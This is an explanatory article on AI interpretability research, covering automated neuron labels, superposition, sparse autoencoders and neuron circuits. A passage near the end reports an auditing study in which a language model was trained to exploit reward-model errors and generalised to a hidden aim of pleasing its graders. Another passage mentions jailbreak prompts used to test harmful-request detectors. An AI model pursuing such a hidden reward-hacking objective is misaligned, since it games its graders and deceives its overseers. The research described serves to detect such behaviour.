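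The team tested six common concepts, including numbers, verbs and locations, which cover about 80,000 of the labels. It designed two tasks for each concept and made sure GPT-2 XL got every input right before the intervention. One task was to complete "The capital of Canada is", and another was to convert two miles into kilometres.

For each task, the researchers chose a percentage of a layer's neurons in three ways: at random, by how well GPT-4's labels matched the concept, and by how closely the neurons' activations followed the concept's words. On most tasks, neurons chosen by label did about as well as random ones. Neurons chosen by labels about numbers did better than random ones, but far worse than neurons chosen by activations. Someone who used the labels to decide which weights to edit would therefore usually do no better than by picking neurons at random.

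This probably has several causes. Many labels were inaccurate. Others may have been accurate but grouped neurons with different functions, as "numerical values" can. Information about a concept was also spread across many neurons. When the team trained a linear classifier to recognise a label's concept, its F1 was 0.73 using 16 neurons with similar labels and 0.69 using 16 random neurons from the same layer. If random neurons contain nearly as much information about a concept, a label for particular neurons adds little.

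The success of choosing neurons by their actual activations complicates this explanation. That method also relies only on what makes neurons fire, yet the neurons chosen this way affected the answers. So firing patterns did help to locate the relevant neurons, but GPT-4's short summaries lost much of the useful information in those patterns. The comparison somewhat favours the activation method, which used the task's own words to choose neurons. Bau and colleagues also chose their "door" neurons by measured activations.

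Even the activation method needed large groups of neurons. In the first layer, the best 20% of neurons accounted for 80% of the effect, but that is 1,280 of 6,400 neurons. Huang and colleagues found no task in which swapping a single neuron changed the model's answer as predicted. They concluded that individual neurons are not the best unit for understanding how a model's representations cause its behaviour. They tested only GPT-2 XL. They still thought GPT-4's labels could be useful for suggesting hypotheses.

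### Meanings that change with the text

OpenAI's warning about unfamiliar text had a precedent in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021). In that paper, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues studied BERT, a 2018 language model whose final layer represents a sentence as 768 numbers. They treated each number as a neuron, although the numbers are outputs of a layer and the neurons OpenAI labelled are units inside feed-forward layers.

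The researchers looked at the sentences that most strongly activated neuron 221. The top questions from the website Quora asked about the meaning of songs, such as Eric Clapton's "Angel". The top sentences from Wikipedia began with a date and described an event, such as a pilot ramming a German bomber in 1940. In the top sentences from novels, characters took a document, a business card or a walkie-talkie out of a briefcase, pocket or coat. Each collection suggests a simple label that does not fit the other two.

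Two annotators looked for patterns in sets of ten sentences without knowing whether the sentences activated a neuron, activated a random direction, or were drawn at random. Both annotators found a pattern in 80% of the sets for neurons, 82% of those for random directions and 14% of the randomly drawn sets. Across four collections of text, a neuron had 2.5 distinct patterns on average.

The patterns were real, but they came largely from the way BERT arranges sentences. In the space with one axis for each of the 768 neurons, sentences about similar things lie close together, and each collection occupies its own region. Within a region, the sentences furthest along an axis are often neighbours, so they share a theme, but that theme changes from one region to another. The same happens along any direction in the space, which is why random directions looked as meaningful as neurons. A theme among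 the top examples is therefore weak evidence that a neuron represents that theme.

Bolukbasi and colleagues found that some words became steadily more or less common as a neuron's activation rose. For example, the word "quick" became rarer among Quora questions as neuron 275's activation increased. They therefore did not conclude that BERT's directions are meaningless. In the novels, 27% of the word-neuron pairs they tested showed a steady trend, but only 7.4% showed one in both the novels and the Wikipedia sentences. They recommended testing every interpretation on several collections of text.

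Some neurons may be less prone to this illusion. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) concerns neurons that make one particular next word more likely. These neurons should behave similarly whatever the topic. The paper's examples came from The Pile, a varied mixture of smaller datasets, and each set of top texts drew on at least two of those datasets. A neuron that responds most strongly to only one kind of text could still mislead researchers. OpenAI's web texts were also more varied than Quora questions, but the 20 texts used for each label came from the extreme end of the neuron's range.

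### Wording that is hard to prove wrong

A label has to be specific enough that a test could show it is wrong. More than 30% of GPT-4's labels contain the phrase "related to", as in "words or parts of words related to the prefix 'an'". That label might cover only words that begin with "an", or also words with other negative prefixes, such as "un" and "non". Other labels contain "mostly", as in "years, mostly from the 1980s and 2000s", which fits whether or not the neuron fires on 1995.

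When a description is ambiguous, people usually ask the speaker what they meant, but that isn't possible with these labels. Huang and colleagues removed ambiguous sentences from their test, which avoids penalising a label for its wording but also makes vague labels look better than they would be in use. Feldhus and Kopf add in their survey, *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (2025), that the same activations can yield different labels depending on the prompt and on which model writes the label.

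OpenAI's method could even give a high score to a label that is too broad. EleutherAI, a research group, points out that if a unit fires on "stop" only in certain contexts, such as after "don't", a simulator that expects it to fire on every "stop" can still get a high correlation. EleutherAI tried a different test, in which a language model decides whether a whole passage should activate the unit. Some of the passages activate it strongly, some weakly and some not at all. This is easier for the language model than guessing a number for every token, so a smaller and cheaper model can test each label on many more passages.

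### Testing the tests

Many of the scores researchers give to labels have similar weaknesses. Oikarinen and colleagues tested 18 of them on units and concepts that matched well, such as the output neuron for an ImageNet class and the images of that class. In the missing labels test, they randomly removed half of the concept's inputs, which makes the label too narrow. In the extra labels test, they added random inputs until the concept covered twice as many, which makes the label too broad. A reliable score should fall in both tests. The table gives the percentage of units for which each score fell, averaged over eight sets of vision and language units.

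| Score | Label too narrow | Label too broad |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 98.7% | 0% |
| Precision | 45.7% | 99.8% |
| F1 | 93.7% | 99.8% |
| Correlation, all inputs | 99.4% | 99.9% |
| Correlation, top and random inputs | 87.8% | 60.3% |

Recall never fell when the label became too broad, and recall is what people commonly test when they look at a neuron's top examples and judge if the label fits. Correlation worked well over all inputs, but it often failed to detect labels that were too broad when half of the inputs were those with the strongest activations, which is how OpenAI had sampled its texts. According to Oikarinen and colleagues, this explains why labels with very high scores did so badly in the audit.

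Only five of the 18 scores passed both tests, among them F1 and ordinary correlation. Most of the others failed because they work poorly for concepts that are rare in the data. If a concept occurs in one text in a thousand, a label that covers those texts and an equal number of others is still right for 99.9% of all texts. Oikarinen and colleagues present the tests as a minimum requirement, so a score that passes them may still have other faults.

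Scoring a label reliably requires knowing where its concept appears. In *Beyond Top Activations*, Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2026) asked people to provide this information for labels on image neurons. Thoroughly checking one label against 50,000 images would cost about $600, so a study of a few thousand neurons could cost around a million dollars. The team also estimated that its online raters were wrong about 23% of the time.

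The team cut the cost in two ways. They used a cheap image model to pick out images likely to contain the concept, and corrected the final score for this selection. They also combined each image's ratings with the model's estimate, allowing for how often raters make mistakes. This let them test 1,000 neuron-label pairs, with 180 images and three raters each, for $2,160. They estimated that a comparable study would otherwise have cost about $90,000.

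Five methods produced the labels, which described 200 neurons in ResNet-50 and ViT-B/16. The best method, the only one designed to explain a neuron's whole range of activity, reached an average correlation of only about 0.2. A label with that correlation accounts for about 4% of the variation in a neuron's activations (0.2² = 0.04). Methods that used large language models, such as MAIA, did no better than simpler ones. MAIA has a language model generate and edit pictures, observe the neuron's response and plan further experiments. In an earlier test described by Atkinson and Feucht, human judges slightly preferred MAIA's descriptions to those written by people. The larger study suggests that people's preferences are a poor guide to how well a label describes a neuron's whole range of activity.

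Some methods now test each label before accepting it. Ji, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Select, Hypothesize and Verify*, generate images from a proposed label and check how often those images activate the neuron. For one neuron in a ResNet-18 classifier, two candidate labels, "small round beards" and "curly dense coat", both seemed to fit the images that activated it most. Images generated from the first label activated the neuron at a rate of 26%, and images from the second at 98%. On ResNet-50, their labels had an average activation rate of 86%, compared with 58% for CLIP-Dissect, an earlier method that used the same list of concepts.

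The method removes labels that fail this check and sets aside neurons without a clear pattern of activity, so some improvement was to be expected. The check can also pass a label that is too narrow, because pictures of curly coats can show that the neuron fires on curly coats but not what else it fires on.

### Labels for a neuron's effect

All of these tests concern what makes a neuron fire. In *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025) instead based labels on how a neuron affects the model's output. They studied neurons in a version of Meta's language model Llama 3.1 8B, along with units from several other models.

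One of their methods, VocabProj, uses the neuron's outgoing weights, which ordinary labels leave out. It multiplies them by the matrix that the model uses to turn its final activations into a score for every token in its vocabulary. The neuron most encourages the tokens with the highest scores and most discourages those with the lowest, and GPT-4o mini summarises both sets in a label. Computing the scores takes one matrix multiplication and no input text, but they leave out any effect the neuron has through later layers. The other method, TokenChange, runs the model on 32 short random texts, forces the neuron to a high value and records which tokens' scores change most.

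A label for a unit's effect on the output can differ from a label for the input that activates it and still be right. One unit fired mainly on sentences about competition in business and finance, but forcing it on made the model write about war. Together, these suggest that the unit promotes the idea of war in phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war". Either description alone would have misled anyone trying to steer the model with the unit.

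The researchers tested each label against both the unit's input and its output. For the input, a language model wrote five sentences that should activate the unit and five that should not, and the label passed if the first group had the higher average activation. For the output, they forced the unit on while the model wrote text, did the same with two random units, and asked GPT-4o mini which of the three sets of text matched the label, which it would get right a third of the time by guessing.

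Labels written from top examples usually did better on the input test, and labels written from the output did better on the output test, often by 15 to 30 percentage points. Combining the two kinds of evidence generally gave the best results on both tests. Ordinary labels for Llama's neurons passed the input test 85.6% of the time, but the test is lenient, since a label passes even if the neuron is only slightly more active on the matching sentences. A label like "color-related words" could pass for a neuron that responds to only a few colours.

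Labels based on output could partly solve OpenAI's puzzle about the full-stop neuron. If forcing the neuron on makes capitalised words more likely, it probably helps to start a new sentence. If it adds to a count of sentences, forcing it on may barely change the next word, because the count might matter only several sentences later or only when the text has a set length. An output label would then contain almost no information, and researchers would have to find the later neurons or attention heads that use the count.

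Newer systems, such as natural language autoencoders, describe a layer's whole activation pattern in words rather than labelling one neuron, but they face the same difficulty. In one test, a second model tries to reconstruct the original activations from the description. According to *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026), success shows that the description contains enough information to identify the activations, but not that it correctly describes what they do. Testing that requires changing the activations and observing how the original model responds. OpenAI's simulator gave the same kind of evidence about single neurons. Feldhus and Kopf make the related criticism that a high simulation score may reflect the simulator's skill at recognising patterns more than the quality of the label.

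### If every label were perfect

Even if all these problems were solved and each of GPT-2 XL's 307,200 neurons had a precise and correct label, reading the labels at five seconds each would take about 427 hours, or nearly eleven 40-hour weeks. Using them to predict the model's next word would take at least as long again, because the reader would have to decide whether each label applied to the text and repeat this for every earlier word whose activations affect the prediction.

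The reader would then know which neurons fire, but not how strongly they fire or what happens next. The labels leave out the model's 1.5 billion weights, almost 4,900 for every label. Reading those weights at five seconds each would take about 238 years without a break. The labels also leave out the attention heads, which control what information moves from one word to another. To explain even a single answer, someone would still have to find out which few neurons matter for it, how they affect one another, and what they compute together.

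## Labels for sparse autoencoder features instead of neurons

People found patterns more easily in AlexNet's principal components than in its neurons, and GPT-4's labels fitted directions in GPT-2 XL far better than they fitted single neurons. One explanation is that networks don't represent features in single neurons. If so, even a carefully worded neuron label describes a mixture of features, and researchers should first find the directions that do represent features and then label those. Sparse autoencoders are designed to find such directions, and after 2023 they became one of the most popular tools in interpretability research.

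### Three features in two units

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, trained very small networks to find out whether a layer can store more features than it has units. The networks take a list of feature values *x*, compress it into a shorter list *h*, and try to recover the original:

*h* = W*x*

*x*′ = ReLU(Wᵀ*h* + *b*)

Each column of the weight matrix *W* gives one feature's direction in the space of hidden units. The network recovers a feature by measuring how far *h* points in that direction. The constants *b* can be set to zero in what follows.

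Suppose there are three features, A, B and C, and only two hidden units. Three directions in a plane can be 120 degrees apart, but they can't all be at right angles to each other. The table gives the values of the two units and the network's readout for each feature before the ReLU.

| Present | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Read-out A | Read-out B | Read-out C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
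| B | −0.5 | 0.87 | −0.5 | 1 | −0.5 |
| C | −0.5 | −0.87 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 1 |
| A and B | 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1 |
| A, B and C | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When only one feature is present, the ReLU turns the two values of −0.5 into zero and the network recovers the input perfectly. When A and B are present together, each reduces the other's output to half strength. When all three are present, they cancel, and the network gives the same output as for an empty input.

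Whether this trade-off is worthwhile depends on how often features occur together. If each feature is present in 1% of inputs, independently of the others, then only about 1% of the inputs that contain any feature contain more than one. If each is present half the time, 57% do. When a trained network had two hidden units and five features that were nearly always present, it stored the two most important features at right angles and did not store the other three. When the features were rare enough, it stored more of them at overlapping angles, which Elhage and colleagues call superposition. Superposition never occurred in networks without the final ReLU, which filters out the small errors.

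Unit 1 is above zero whenever A is present, except when B and C are too, so "A" is an excellent label for it. "B" is a good label for unit 2, which fails to fire on B only when C is also present. But C never pushes either unit above zero, so someone could label both units accurately, by the usual standard of when they fire, and never learn that the network stores C.

### Are neurons really mixtures?

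In one small language model, a single neuron responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. For several years the leading explanation of such polysemantic neurons was superposition, in which a layer represents more features than it has neurons, so at least some neurons have to take part in several features.

A neuron can fire on several features without superposition, though. Suppose a layer has two neurons and stores only two features, one as (0.7, 0.7) and the other as (0.7, −0.7). These directions are at right angles, so the features don't interfere with each other, yet the first neuron fires on both. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) makes this point about rotated features in general. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) says that superposition remains a hypothesis for large language models. It adds that the methods designed to undo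 superposition can find interpretable features even where it is absent, so their success doesn't prove that superposition exists.

In October 2026 Cammarata, who had helped to propose the hypothesis, argued against it. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* argues that most neurons have one main function, and that researchers, including Cammarata, had misinterpreted the famous examples. The best known was a neuron in the image classifier InceptionV1 that fired on the faces of cats and the fronts of cars. Cammarata now thinks that this label was wrong and that the neuron detects a pointed, V-shaped outline. According to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, it also fires on pool tables and foxes, but not on a dobermann's face or a snail's shell.

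Cammarata's alternative explanation is that neurons start responding to related things during training. One neuron in a language model detected "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who looked only at the end result might call it an arbitrary mixture. Cammarata also attributes some of the uninterpretable neurons to poor architecture. Hardly any neurons in InceptionV1's last layer were interpretable, but 99% to 100% of them were in versions with newer architectural features and the same size and training data.

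Neurons in language models such as Qwen3-32B can be negative as well as positive, so Cammarata's audit treats the two sides, or "poles", separately. Cammarata estimates that about 90% of the poles in Qwen3-32B have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remain unexplained. Cammarata also re-examined GPT-2 XL, whose neurons OpenAI had labelled in a project that Cammarata started. By that project's most generous measure, 1.7% of the neurons were interpretable, whereas about 70% of the neurons in Cammarata's new random sample of 500 had one main meaning.

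The blogger thezvi objects in *I Can See Everything* that the jump from 1.7% to 90% compares figures from different models that were measured differently. The old figure depended on how well a short label predicted a neuron's activations, while the new one depends on whether the neuron's activity is coherent. Cammarata agrees that the share depends on the threshold, particularly on how many weak activations are counted. A neuron can have a single role that is hard to describe briefly. One in the essay tracks the sense of righteousness when a bargain turns out better than the expensive alternative.

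According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'*, Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, called the work interesting but not a significant change to the big picture, and said it defined a neuron with one meaning too loosely. Hindustan Times reports that he also worried about completeness, joking that a neuron for pointed objects could be part of a plan to take over the world when it fires together with a neuron for socks. This worry would remain even if every neuron had exactly one meaning, because it concerns what neurons do in combination.

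### How a sparse autoencoder works

If some features do lie across many neurons, somebody has to find them without knowing in advance what they are. A sparse autoencoder is a separate, auxiliary network that researchers train for this on recorded activations from one layer of a model. It has two parts. The encoder turns the layer's activations *a* into a much longer list of numbers *f*, and the decoder tries to rebuild the activations from that list:

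*f* = ReLU(W_enc *a* + *b*_enc)

*â* = W_dec *f* + *b*_dec

Training then minimises

loss = |*a* − *â*|² + λ × (sum of the values in *f*)

The squared difference is the reconstruction term, which penalises the autoencoder for losing information. The sparsity term pushes most values in *f* to zero, so that a few active entries have to account for each input. Some versions penalise the number of active entries instead of their sum, or keep only the few largest. The constant λ sets the relative weight of the two terms. Each entry of *f* has a corresponding column of W_dec, which is a direction in the layer, and people call these entries the autoencoder's features. Calling them features assumes that the model itself represents them, which has to be shown.

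For the network with two hidden units, an autoencoder with three entries could learn the directions for A, B and C, including C, which the unit labels missed. But suppose it measures each feature as the network does. When A and B are present together, the activations are (0.5, 0.87), the encoder gives 0.5 for each feature, and the decoder rebuilds (0.25, 0.43), which is half as long as it should be. An autoencoder with a fourth entry could remove this error by learning "A with B" as a direction of its own, even though the network has no such feature. The sparsity term would stay the same, because one entry of 1 adds as much to it as two of 0.5, so the total loss would fall.

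Real autoencoders are much larger. One of the first trained on a language model turned a layer of 512 neurons into more than 4,000 features. Google published autoencoders for every layer of two of its Gemma 2 models, including some with 131,000 features each. Labelling every feature in that collection would require tens of millions of labels.

Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, built a system to label sparse autoencoder features. They recorded each feature's activations over ten million tokens and had a language model write labels from short passages with the activating words marked, much as OpenAI had done with neurons. Labels written from the strongest activations were concise and specific but missed much of what the feature did, while those written from a wider range could become too broad to mean anything.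 About 15% of the features in the 131,000-feature autoencoders never fired in the sample, so they could not be labelled.

### Better labels

Labels fit sparse autoencoder features better than they fit neurons. In 2023, researchers at Anthropic had a person rate the interpretability of neurons and features from a small language model on a 14-point scale. The median feature scored 12 and the median neuron scored 0, which meant the rater couldn't form a hypothesis about it. Paulo and colleagues also found that features were much more interpretable than neurons in much larger models. To check whether sparsity alone explained the difference, they kept only the few most active neurons on each input, and the features were still more interpretable.

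Each label was scored by asking a language model which passages should activate the feature, and whether the right words in a passage were marked. The label "Third-person singular feminine pronouns and nouns indicating female presence" scored 0.95 and 0.88 on these tests. A vaguer label, covering proper and common nouns for "people, places, ideas, or concepts", scored 0.68 and 0.56, and a reader would learn little from it even if it had scored higher.

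Some features had no simple description in terms of input. One made the model write words about reputation, although no obvious kind of text activated it. Paulo and colleagues therefore added a score for whether a label predicts the effect of forcing the feature on. The same distinction between what activates a feature and what it does to the output matters for neuron labels.

A plain average of label scores can mislead because it counts rarely and frequently firing features equally. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind give an extreme hypothetical case in which a layer has 2,000 activations and its autoencoder has 100,000 features. Of these features, 98,000 each fire on one particular pair of words, while the other 2,000 fire all the time and together reconstruct the whole layer. The average score would be very high because 98% of the features have perfect labels, but nobody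 would understand the 2,000 that reconstruct the layer. The researchers propose weighting each feature's score by how often it fires. Real autoencoders do contain features that fire on more than 10% of tokens and are often hard to interpret.

The other reason is that labels can score well even when the network has learned nothing. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) applied sparse autoencoders to transformers with random weights, and the features' labels scored about as well as those from trained models. This can happen because even a random network gives the word "Tuesday" the same initial vector every time it appears, so an autoencoder can find a direction that fires on "Tuesday". The label correctly describes the input text, but it is not evidence that the network has learned anything about Tuesdays.

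### Trying to use the features

Smith and colleagues wanted a test of sparse autoencoders that didn't depend on anyone's idea of interpretability. They reasoned that if the autoencoders had found the concepts a model uses, the features should help with a task people already care about. They chose detecting harmful requests to a chatbot, Gemma 2 9B, and published mostly negative results in 2025.

Their training set had 4,046 prompts, which mixed harmful requests with ordinary ones. Some of the harmful prompts came with jailbreaks, wordings meant to trick a model into complying. Some alarming prompts were made harmless, for example by asking only for the text's word count. To test whether a detector had learned to recognize harmful intent or just the surface of the training examples, they used a separate set of 3,850 prompts from other collections, with jailbreaks and disguises that were not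 in the training data.

The rival method was a linear probe, a weighted sum of all the layer's activations, with uninterpretable weights fitted to labelled examples. The researchers scored each detector by the chance that it would rank a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one, so guessing gives 0.5. The linear probe scored 1.0 on the training data and 0.999 on the new kinds of prompt.

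The researchers expected the autoencoder to do better on the new prompts, since a detector built from a few meaningful features should be less likely to learn accidental patterns, but it did worse. No single feature could properly separate even the training examples. A combination of about 20 could, and it also worked on fresh prompts of the same kind, but it did distinctly worse on the new kinds. Training the autoencoders further on chat conversations closed only about half of the gap.

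Reconstruction error was part of the trouble. The researchers trained a linear probe on the autoencoder's reconstructed activations instead of the real ones. This lowered the probe's score by only 0.0018 on familiar prompts, but by 0.048 on the new kinds of prompt, or 0.039 with the further training, so the score there fell from nearly perfect to about 0.95. The autoencoder had discarded information that was useful to the probe, and labelling the remaining features could not recover it.

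It isn't clear what this means for the features. Harmful intent may not be a combination of a few simpler concepts, or the autoencoder may have learned the right concepts badly or missed some of them. Smith and colleagues think several of these explanations are true. After this and similar results elsewhere, their team moved most of its effort away from sparse autoencoders, though it still expects them to be useful for some things.

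One of those similar results, on probing, comes from *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni and colleagues, 2025), which compared detectors across a wide range of datasets. Autoencoder features sometimes performed best on individual datasets, mainly when many training labels were wrong or there were few examples, but simple logistic regression did better on average. Adding the features to a collection of ordinary methods brought no consistent gain. The researchers had hoped the features would help, and in *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing* they describe being fooled repeatedly by promising results that disappeared once they tried hard to find a good baseline.

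Steering tests a label more directly, by checking whether the feature has the effect its label implies. A researcher finds a feature labelled "cake", forces it on, and sees whether the model writes about cake. *AxBench* (2025) compared this with other methods of control and found that simple ones, including asking for the topic in the prompt, did better.

But the labels were partly to blame. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) kept the autoencoders but replaced the method of choosing labels used for Neuronpedia, a public website for browsing features. The features then steered as well as *AxBench*'s version of LoRA, which trains a small set of extra weights for steering. So the autoencoders had contained useful directions, but the labels had led people to pick the wrong ones. Gur-Arieh and colleagues had seen the same mismatch in the unit that fired on business competition but made the model write about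 war.

Researchers can also find good directions without an autoencoder. *Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups* (2026) builds each feature from a group of neurons that tend to fire together, and on Llama 3.1, Gemma 2 and GPT-2 these features steered the models better than autoencoder features did. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) say in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that plain neurons are as sparse a starting point for tracing circuits as autoencoder features.

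There may also be no single set of features to label. Paulo and Belrose, in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025), trained autoencoders that differed only in their random starting weights. For one with 131,000 features, trained on a layer of Llama 3 8B, only 30% of the features were shared between runs. The other features might each have a sensible label, but different starting weights would have produced a different list. This matters a lot to someone who reads the list as an inventory of the model's concepts, though it would not matter much if the lists described the same concepts at different levels of detail.

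A general feature can also stop firing on cases that a narrower feature already covers, which researchers call feature absorption. A feature for words that begin with S might skip "short" because the autoencoder has a separate feature for "short" and uses only that one to keep fewer features active. The label "begins with S" would be nearly right, but readers couldn't tell from it which words the feature misses. A newer design, the Matryoshka autoencoder, reduces this problem substantially.

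### Features of the activations or features of the model

Better training might fix many of these faults, but Chughtai and Bushnaq (2025) argue in *Activation space interpretability may be doomed* that one would remain. An autoencoder is trained only on a layer's activations, so it finds whatever helps to summarise them. People want to know which features the rest of the model uses, and the activations alone don't determine this.

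The networks for AND, OR and XOR share their hidden neurons, so an autoencoder trained on those neurons' activations would find the same features in all three. Even perfect labels for those features could not reveal that the networks compute different functions.

Chughtai and Bushnaq's own examples are closer to what might happen in a large model. Suppose a network takes in two numbers, *x* and *y*, which always lie on some complicated curve in the data, and the network never uses this fact. The curve will still be there in the activations. An autoencoder will find it, and a researcher may well think it important. The data that language models read is full of such regularities, and no model can use them all. The random transformers seem to be an extreme case, since all the structure in their activations comes from the text and the wiring, not from learning.

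Suppose a model represents red squares, blue squares, red circles and blue circles, and its later layers use colour and shape separately. An autoencoder can describe each object with one active feature ("red square") or two ("red" and "square"). The sparsity term favours one active feature, so the autoencoder will learn the four combinations. All four labels will be correct, but none will name a feature the model uses. The "A with B" entry in the two-unit network would be the same kind of combination.

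Their last example concerns the by-products of a calculation in which ten neurons together approximate *x*². The next layer reads only the weighted combination of the ten that gives *x*² and ignores the other nine independent directions. The ten activations alone don't reveal which combination matters, though in a case this small a researcher could find it from the outgoing weights. A layer of 40,000 neurons might compute 80,000 such functions at once, each spread over ten neurons, so that the groups overlap. An autoencoder might then return many directions that seem related to each function and make some sense, but don't match what the next layer reads.

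The replies under *Activation space interpretability may be doomed* mostly accept its examples but dispute how much they matter. The most practical reply is that researchers can test a feature by forcing it on, and that if the output changes as expected, the model must be using something close to that feature. Anthropic did this in 2024 with a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in its model Claude, which then mentioned the bridge in its answers whatever the topic. The post's defenders answer that such a test shows that a direction has an effect, but that a direction only similar to the model's own feature would have nearly the same effect. They also ask how anybody would know what the ideal change in behaviour looks like.

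Another commenter thought it hardly mattered whether the model thinks "red square" or "red" and "square", because the model doesn't think in English anyway, and the effects of "red" on later layers can be worked out by adding up those of "red square" and "red circle". In this view, someone who knows which concepts are present has already learned a great deal, even without knowing how the model divides them. The reply was that the same defence works for the raw neurons, which contain all of the information in the layer, while an autoencoder loses some. If being able to reconstruct the model's features from later computation is good enough, there was no need to look for better units than neurons.

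I think the commenter is only partly right. A list that includes "red square" is easier to read and more useful than 40,000 activations. But by the commenter's own argument, the later computation still has to be examined separately, which labels were supposed to make unnecessary.

Chughtai and Bushnaq accept that their argument has limits. Autoencoders don't always learn combinations. If three features from one family and three from another are active at once, describing every pairing takes nine active entries and listing the features separately takes six, so sparsity favours the separate list. But the model could be using the pairings in that case, and the sparser description would again be the wrong one. They also agree that their argument isn't conclusive, which is why they put "may be" in the title.

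They propose giving the method more information about the model. Transcoders, for example, learn to predict a layer's output from its input, and crosscoders describe several layers together. One commenter pointed out that the basic versions have some of the same weaknesses. If a layer rotates the curve of *x* and *y* without using it, a crosscoder will still find the curve on both sides. Chughtai and Bushnaq agreed, and their colleagues at Apollo Research were trying to break up the weights directly instead. Weights are harder to work with because there are so many of them, but they determine everything the model does.

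### Searching for something nobody has described

A linear probe needs examples of the thing it should detect, and someone looking for unknown faults doesn't have any. A list of labelled features can be useful here even if it is incomplete and partly wrong, because a person can read through it and notice something odd.

This happened to Smith and colleagues during their unsuccessful attempt to detect harmful requests. One of the features that best separated harmful prompts from harmless ones seemed to respond to question marks. They checked the data and found that only the harmless collection contained questions, while the harmful prompts were all instructions, so a detector could have scored well by looking for question marks. Cleaning the data also helped the linear probe that went on to beat the autoencoder, but they doubt they would have noticed the problem with probes alone. Kantamneni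 and colleagues could find such flaws without an autoencoder, by reading the texts that most strongly activated an ordinary probe. In both cases the researchers learned something about the dataset rather than about the model.

Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) tried a search of this kind in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. They first taught a language model about errors in reward models, the automatic graders that companies use in training, and then trained it to exploit some of those errors. One supposed error was a preference for recipes that contain chocolate. The model also exploited errors it had never been rewarded for exploiting, so it had apparently learned a general aim of pleasing the graders.

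Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it. Three uncovered the objective. Between them they used sparse autoencoder features, prompts designed to provoke bad behaviour, and searches of the training data. The fourth team, which could exchange messages with the model but had no access to its weights or training data, failed.

Labelled features can give such a team a lead. If features related to reward models are active while the model writes a recipe, the team can investigate a connection that someone who saw only the recipe might miss. But the label can't establish the model's objective, because the same feature could be active in a model that has learned about reward models but doesn't optimize for their scores. To establish the objective, the teams needed to see the model's behavior and its training data. The successful teams had several tools, and the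 fourth team lacked both the weights and the training data, so the contest doesn't show how the successful teams would have done with the training data but without the features.

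## Neuron circuits in Llama 3.1 8B

At the 2026 ICML machine learning conference, Arora and colleagues presented the best recent case for keeping neurons as the units of explanation. They took one task at a time and looked for the neurons that matter to it, rather than trying to describe what every neuron does in general. Researchers call such a set of units and the connections between them a circuit.

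### Where to look for neurons

Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers of 14,336 neurons each, or about 459,000 in all. Each neuron calculates two weighted sums of its inputs, passes one of them through a nonlinear function and multiplies the results, so its activation can be positive or negative. The output projection matrix then combines the layer's 14,336 activations into the 4,096 numbers that the layer outputs.

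Earlier comparisons between neurons and learned features often used those 4,096 outputs as the "neurons". Arora and colleagues instead used the activations before the projection, and their circuits were about 100 times smaller. They suspect this is because the nonlinear function acts on each activation separately, which encourages the network to align its features with individual neurons. The network has no similar incentive to align them with individual outputs of the projection.

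To find a circuit, researchers need to score how much each neuron contributes to an answer. Removing the neurons one by one would mean rerunning the model hundreds of thousands of times, so they estimate the contributions from slopes. Arora and colleagues used pairs of sentences that need different verbs, such as "The parents", which continues with "are", and "The parent", which continues with "is". The model gives every possible next word a score, and the margin is its score for the right verb minus its score for the wrong one. For each neuron,

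contribution = (activation on this sentence − activation on its pair) × (change in margin per unit of activation)

The slope in the second bracket is reliable only for small changes, because the model isn't linear. An older method, integrated gradients, averages the slope over several steps between the two activations, which took ten passes through the model here. RelP worked better and needs only one pass. It freezes the model's nonlinear parts, including the attention patterns, at their values for the given sentence. The attention patterns determine how much each word draws on the words before it.

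After freezing, each neuron still multiplies two sums. Suppose they are 3 and 4, so the neuron outputs 12. Multiplying each sum by its slope gives 3 × 4 = 12 for one and 4 × 3 = 12 for the other, for a total credit of 24. RelP therefore halves the credit at every such multiplication, so that the contributions add up to the neuron's output.

### Faithfulness and completeness

A high contribution score is only an estimate, so the researchers tested each circuit on the real model. They kept the neurons with the highest scores, fixed all the others at their average activations, and measured the margin again. They also did the reverse, fixing the circuit's neurons and leaving the others alone. This gives two measures:

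faithfulness = (margin with only the circuit working − margin with no neurons working) / (margin of the full model − margin with no neurons working)

completeness = (margin with everything except the circuit working − margin with no neurons working) / (margin of the full model − margin with no neurons working)

Each margin is an average over the test sentences, and a neuron that isn't working is fixed at its average value. Suppose the margin is 5 for the full model and 1 with no neurons working. If the circuit alone gives a margin of 4.6, its faithfulness is (4.6 − 1)/(5 − 1) = 0.9. If the model without the circuit gives 1.4, the completeness is (1.4 − 1)/(5 − 1) = 0.1. A perfect circuit scores 1 on faithfulness and, despite the name, 0 on completeness, because the model without it should do no better than a model with no neurons working.

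The test needs both faithfulness and completeness. If a model has backup neurons, a circuit and another set of neurons could each reproduce the margin perfectly. The circuit's faithfulness would then be 1, but its completeness would be far from 0.

On four kinds of sentence that test subject-verb agreement, circuits of about 200 neurons scored nearly perfectly on both measures and were as small as circuits made of sparse autoencoder features. The count includes a neuron once for each position in the sentence where the circuit uses it, so there may be fewer than 200 different neurons. The researchers chose the neurons using 300 pairs of sentences of each kind and tested the circuits on 40 others, but all the sentences of a kind followed the same template. The results were similar in two Gemma 2 models.

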